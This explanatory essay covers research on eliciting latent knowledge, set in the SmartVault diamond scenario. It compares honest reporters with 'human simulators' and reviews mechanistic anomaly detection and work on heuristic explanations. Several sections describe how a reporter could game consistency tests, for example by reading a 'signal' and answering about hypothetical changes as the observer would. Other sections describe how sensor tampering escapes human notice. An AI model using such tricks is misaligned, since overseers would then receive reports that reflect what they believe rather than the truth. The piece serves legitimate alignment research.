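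This is a structural test restricted to causal relations. The restriction deals with Newman's objection, because merely defining a relation on three neurons doesn't affect what happens when one of them changes. Demski also suggests allowing for people's uncertainty about causes by calculating a reporter's mismatch under each causal theory that people take seriously and averaging the results, with more weight on the more probable theories. A reporter whose story fits only improbable theories is probably a bad one.

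Demski objects that reasoning often runs in the opposite direction from causation. A program that samples each cause in a Bayes net before its effects would pass the test, but Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common family of methods for approximate inference, would fail it. One version starts with a guess for every variable, then repeatedly redraws each variable to fit the current values of the others.

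Suppose the program's current guess is that the camera is normal and the screen shows a diamond. Redrawing the diamond's location then gives "there". If a tester overwrites the screen's value with "empty", the next redraw gives "gone". Changing the screen has changed the diamond in the program, although switching off a real screen would not affect a real diamond. The SmartVault's predictor also has to infer causes from their effects, because it works out what is in the vault from the opening video.

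An honest system could therefore fail the causal test because of how it does inference, while an accurate model of the observer's beliefs could pass, since the observer also knows that thieves remove diamonds and that cameras film what is in front of them. Restricting the structural test to causal relations makes it stricter but doesn't remove the overlap between the two.

### Consistency under interventions

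Demski next proposed testing what the predictor would conclude about a change, instead of tracing its effects inside the network. The reporter would have to edit the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer were different. People would then ask other questions one at a time, without telling the reporter which edit is in force, and judge whether the answers make a plausible story. In the version the Center describes, training looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then reruns all later steps of the predictor's computation.

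Suppose people ask what would happen if the diamond simply vanished. With a direct translator, the edit removes the diamond from the predictor's internal model, and rerunning the predictor gives an empty pedestal and a lighter reading on the pressure plate. A plain human simulator bases its answers on the video, so the obvious edit is to make the video show an empty pedestal. An observer who saw that video would infer a thief, so the simulator would report one, even though making the diamond vanish doesn't put a thief in the building.

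The test needs a clear way to edit the predictor for each answer, which may not exist if the predictor doesn't store its claims in a fixed place. A reporter can also fake its response to the interventions by checking one part of the predictor, which the Center calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the observer. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the change people are asking about, and simulates an observer answering questions about that change.

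Training would even favour this trick, because editing the signal is the smallest change. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,000 possible changes, whereas removing a diamond from a detailed physical model could mean altering thousands of numbers. The resulting answers are as coherent as the observer's own reasoning. The observer's net includes causes and effects, so a belief model can give a plausible account of a hypothetical vault as well as the actual one.

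Demski points out that this reporter is suspicious because it reads from the same place whatever the question is, and asks whether one could use that fact to repair the proposal. The trick also helps only if training rewards passing the test. The experiments that copied activations between runs of language models didn't face this problem, because nobody had trained the models to pass.

Another contest proposal would make the predictor rely on the translation. Partway through making a prediction, the predictor would pass a translated description of the situation to an AI that reasons with the human's model, then use the result. An honest translation might save the predictor a lot of work, but a human simulator would save it none, because the predictor has to forecast the video before the simulator can run.

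The Center's counterexample is a predictor that needs some unrelated calculation done. The reporter describes a room with a computer in the corner that is running this calculation and whose output affects what happens next. The second AI then does the calculation to work out what will happen. The predictor's success would depend on the description, even though it has almost nothing to do with the vault. Requiring the system to exploit a structure therefore doesn't guarantee that the structure describes the right thing.

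### Why the answers fit together

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about another approach, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers will usually match this expectation. The direct translator's answers are consistent because it exposes some relation between the two facts that the predictor contains. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the observer's expectations, and because the video has the correlations the observer expects.

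Christiano and colleagues didn't have a definition of a reason, but roughly they meant a way to verify that the answers will be consistent. You can always check by running the system on many inputs, but there may be a shorter way. For example, if one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another stands for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a large weight connects them, that connection explains most of the agreement between the answers.

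A belief model could have a similar connection between "the observer thinks the diamond is there at ten minutes" and "the observer thinks the diamond is there at eleven minutes". A tester who examined only this connection would find the same overlap again. The explanation has to go back to whatever sets the first neuron, which is the predictor's inference about the diamond for the translator and the predicted video for the simulator.

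One of their suggestions was to treat consistency as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the corresponding parts of their models. By Bayes' rule:

odds of H after finding the reason = prior odds of H × P(reason | H) / P(reason | some other reporter)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prior odds of a reporter being correct are one to a million, and it passes 20 independent checks. A correct reporter would pass them all, and a random one would pass each with probability 1/2. The likelihood ratio is then 2²⁰, or about a million, which raises the odds to roughly even. But if the tester finds machinery in the reporter that searches for answers until they pass, the reporter would have passed whether or not it was correct. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at one to a million.

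They also considered preferring reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor. That might fail if the simulator uses the predictor's model of people, because what makes its answers consistent would then also be in the predictor.

This approach could make the structural test work by having testers ask where a match comes from instead of how close it is. Two reporters with the same resemblance score could then be judged differently. The approach depends on a good account of explanation, which the Center has been trying to develop ever since.

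### Is the diamond on camera for the normal reason?

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had shifted almost entirely to this approach, as Christiano explained in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A method would find the reason why the predictor expects a diamond on camera in training cases without tampering, for instance that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, it would check whether the same reason applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer holds because the arrangement of atoms changed.

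Training cases in which the observer is always right can't separate the two reporters, but this method can use them to learn the normal reason for an answer. The explanation has to cover the predictor, because within a human simulator alone, the reason for answering "safe" is that the predicted screen shows a diamond, and that reason applies just as well when the camera is looping.

Christiano sketched how such a method might decide which reasons to trust. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of tampering in training. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good ones. A new case is suspicious if some such set leaves out its reason. Here are two made-up training sets, with ε = 0.002:

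| Why the diamond looks safe | Share with many thefts in training | Share with few thefts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| The SmartVault stops a thief | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the training data includes many thefts, a set of reasons can leave out tampering but not a successful defence, so the method flags only tampering. If it includes few thefts, a set can leave out either, so the method flags a clever new defence as well as a fake picture. In the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a reader called Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

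Christiano's possible solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the SmartVault stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers has to fool each sensor. The method would look for an explanation that fits the training cases and accounts for each reading in the new case, but leaves the agreement between the readings as unexplained as possible. After a successful defence, any such explanation has to rely on the diamond being safe, which also explains why the readings agree. After tampering, an explanation can account for each reading without explaining their agreement. Whether this works depends on details of explanation that the Center hadn't settled.

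### The search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a plan with three difficult parts: defining an explanation, finding one for each important behaviour, and checking whether a particular case is an instance of it. The Center considered finding explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple intuitive argument that this should be practical. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two mechanisms could be quite different yet too hard to tell apart.

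*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model gets a low loss for a different reason from the one that explains its low average loss. It proposes to detect these anomalies with heuristic arguments, which can be much shorter than proofs because they don't have to be certain.

The looping camera illustrates this kind of argument. If thieves take the diamond 10% of the time and the camera independently loops 1% of the time, the screen misleads the observer with probability 0.001. Someone who instead watched 100 random cases would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. But if a thief loops the camera whenever they take the diamond, the probability is 0.1, and the argument must include that link to get the right answer.

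The explanations need not make sense to people. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that an algorithm uses to estimate how the network will behave, and it may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself. A tester would get a verdict without seeing which states stand for the diamond, so this version replaces the comparison of structures.

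Other researchers have tried to detect anomalies without waiting for a theory of explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use internal features of models with implanted quirks. On some tasks, these detectors separated unusual cases from normal ones well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a tester has to know what counts as one mechanism in order to flag an unusual one. Current methods for splitting up activations don't provide this, because they identify active features, while the mechanisms are in the network's weights.

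The Alignment Research Center has since shifted its emphasis. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, describes anomaly detection as optional and mostly on the back burner. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The main work is now on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. One success is an algorithm that, averaged over possible settings of the weights, estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than random sampling does.

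The researcher adds that the plan still needs a precise definition of good behaviour, and that improving the world has to count differently from making the user think it has improved. Choosing what to estimate therefore still requires distinguishing facts from beliefs.

Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he gives less than even odds. He estimates a roughly 10% chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help people reward a model according to the causes of what they observe, but the Center hasn't worked on this recently because finding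 explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

### Learning history as a tie-breaker

How two reporters learned to answer might distinguish them even if they give the same answers. The 2022 Alignment Forum post that applied Putnam's argument to ELK suggested tracking when each of the predictor's concepts arose. Its author compared these concepts to names. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other speakers learned it from them. Someone who studied only how people use the word today would miss this useful evidence.

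The proposal is to interpret the predictor while it is still simple and update the interpretation as it grows. If the next batch of training data is about cats, researchers can watch for a new circuit that recognises cats, and use that observation when they interpret the circuit later. Similarly, a state that first appeared while the predictor was learning from videos of diamonds without people would be more likely to represent diamonds than somebody's beliefs about them. This record would help the structural test by identifying the states to compare. But it might be of little use if the predictor reorganised its concepts, as in the switch from cells to objects that made the sequence of gradually updated reporters fail.

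Teleosemantic accounts give history a larger role, holding that a state represents whatever selection favoured it for tracking. A frog's brain has cells that respond to small dark moving things, and these cells helped the frog's ancestors because such things were usually flies. It is unclear whether the cells represent flies or just small dark moving things, since the two nearly always went together.

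Christiano and colleagues use a similar idea informally. They count it as one sign that a model knows a fact if an internal feature correlates with the fact and the model has a lower loss because of that correlation. This criterion works fairly well for the predictor, which learns from recorded video. A state that tracks the diamond lowers the predictor's loss whenever the diamond's location affects what the cameras record. A state that tracks a guard's beliefs lowers the loss by helping the predictor forecast what the guard will do.

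The reporter learns from human labels, which depend on the diamond only through what the labeller believes:

diamond → video → labeller's belief → label

If every label is correct, the reporter is in the same position as the frog. If some labels are wrong, training favors reporting what the human believes, since a human simulator copies the mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, expects a sufficiently powerful system to model the labeller, because the best explanation of the labels includes the person who gives them.

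Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about reducing the errors. People could penalise only the answers they are confident are wrong, and an AI critic could point out how a labeller might be mistaken. If 10,000 examples are enough for training, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. These measures stop training from favouring the labeller's belief, but they don't make it favour the fact. An operator who knows about the tampering can provide labels that favour the fact over the observer's belief, but not over the operator's own belief. Gradient descent responds only to the labels, even if people intend them to teach the reporter about diamonds.

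A teleosemantic account would replace the structural test with a question about the network's learning history, and the answer might not matter to someone who wants to find the diamond. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center argued that a network's weights screen off its training, meaning that one can explain its behaviour from the weights and inputs without knowing how it got the weights. Two reporters with identical weights and predictors would give identical answers in every contrast case, even if one had learned its weights from labels and the other had got them by chance.

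A model's learning history may still be useful evidence, because obfuscation can hide how the trained weights work. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms, before anything can obscure it.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also addresses the risk of disguised activations. It uses influence functions instead of looking for patterns in the activations. These functions estimate how an output would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. Christiano and colleagues had suggested using the same tool to find labelling errors that push a reporter towards simulation. A wrong answer in a contrast case would be good evidence of a human simulator if it depended heavily on mislabelled examples. But if every label was correct, there would be no such examples to find.
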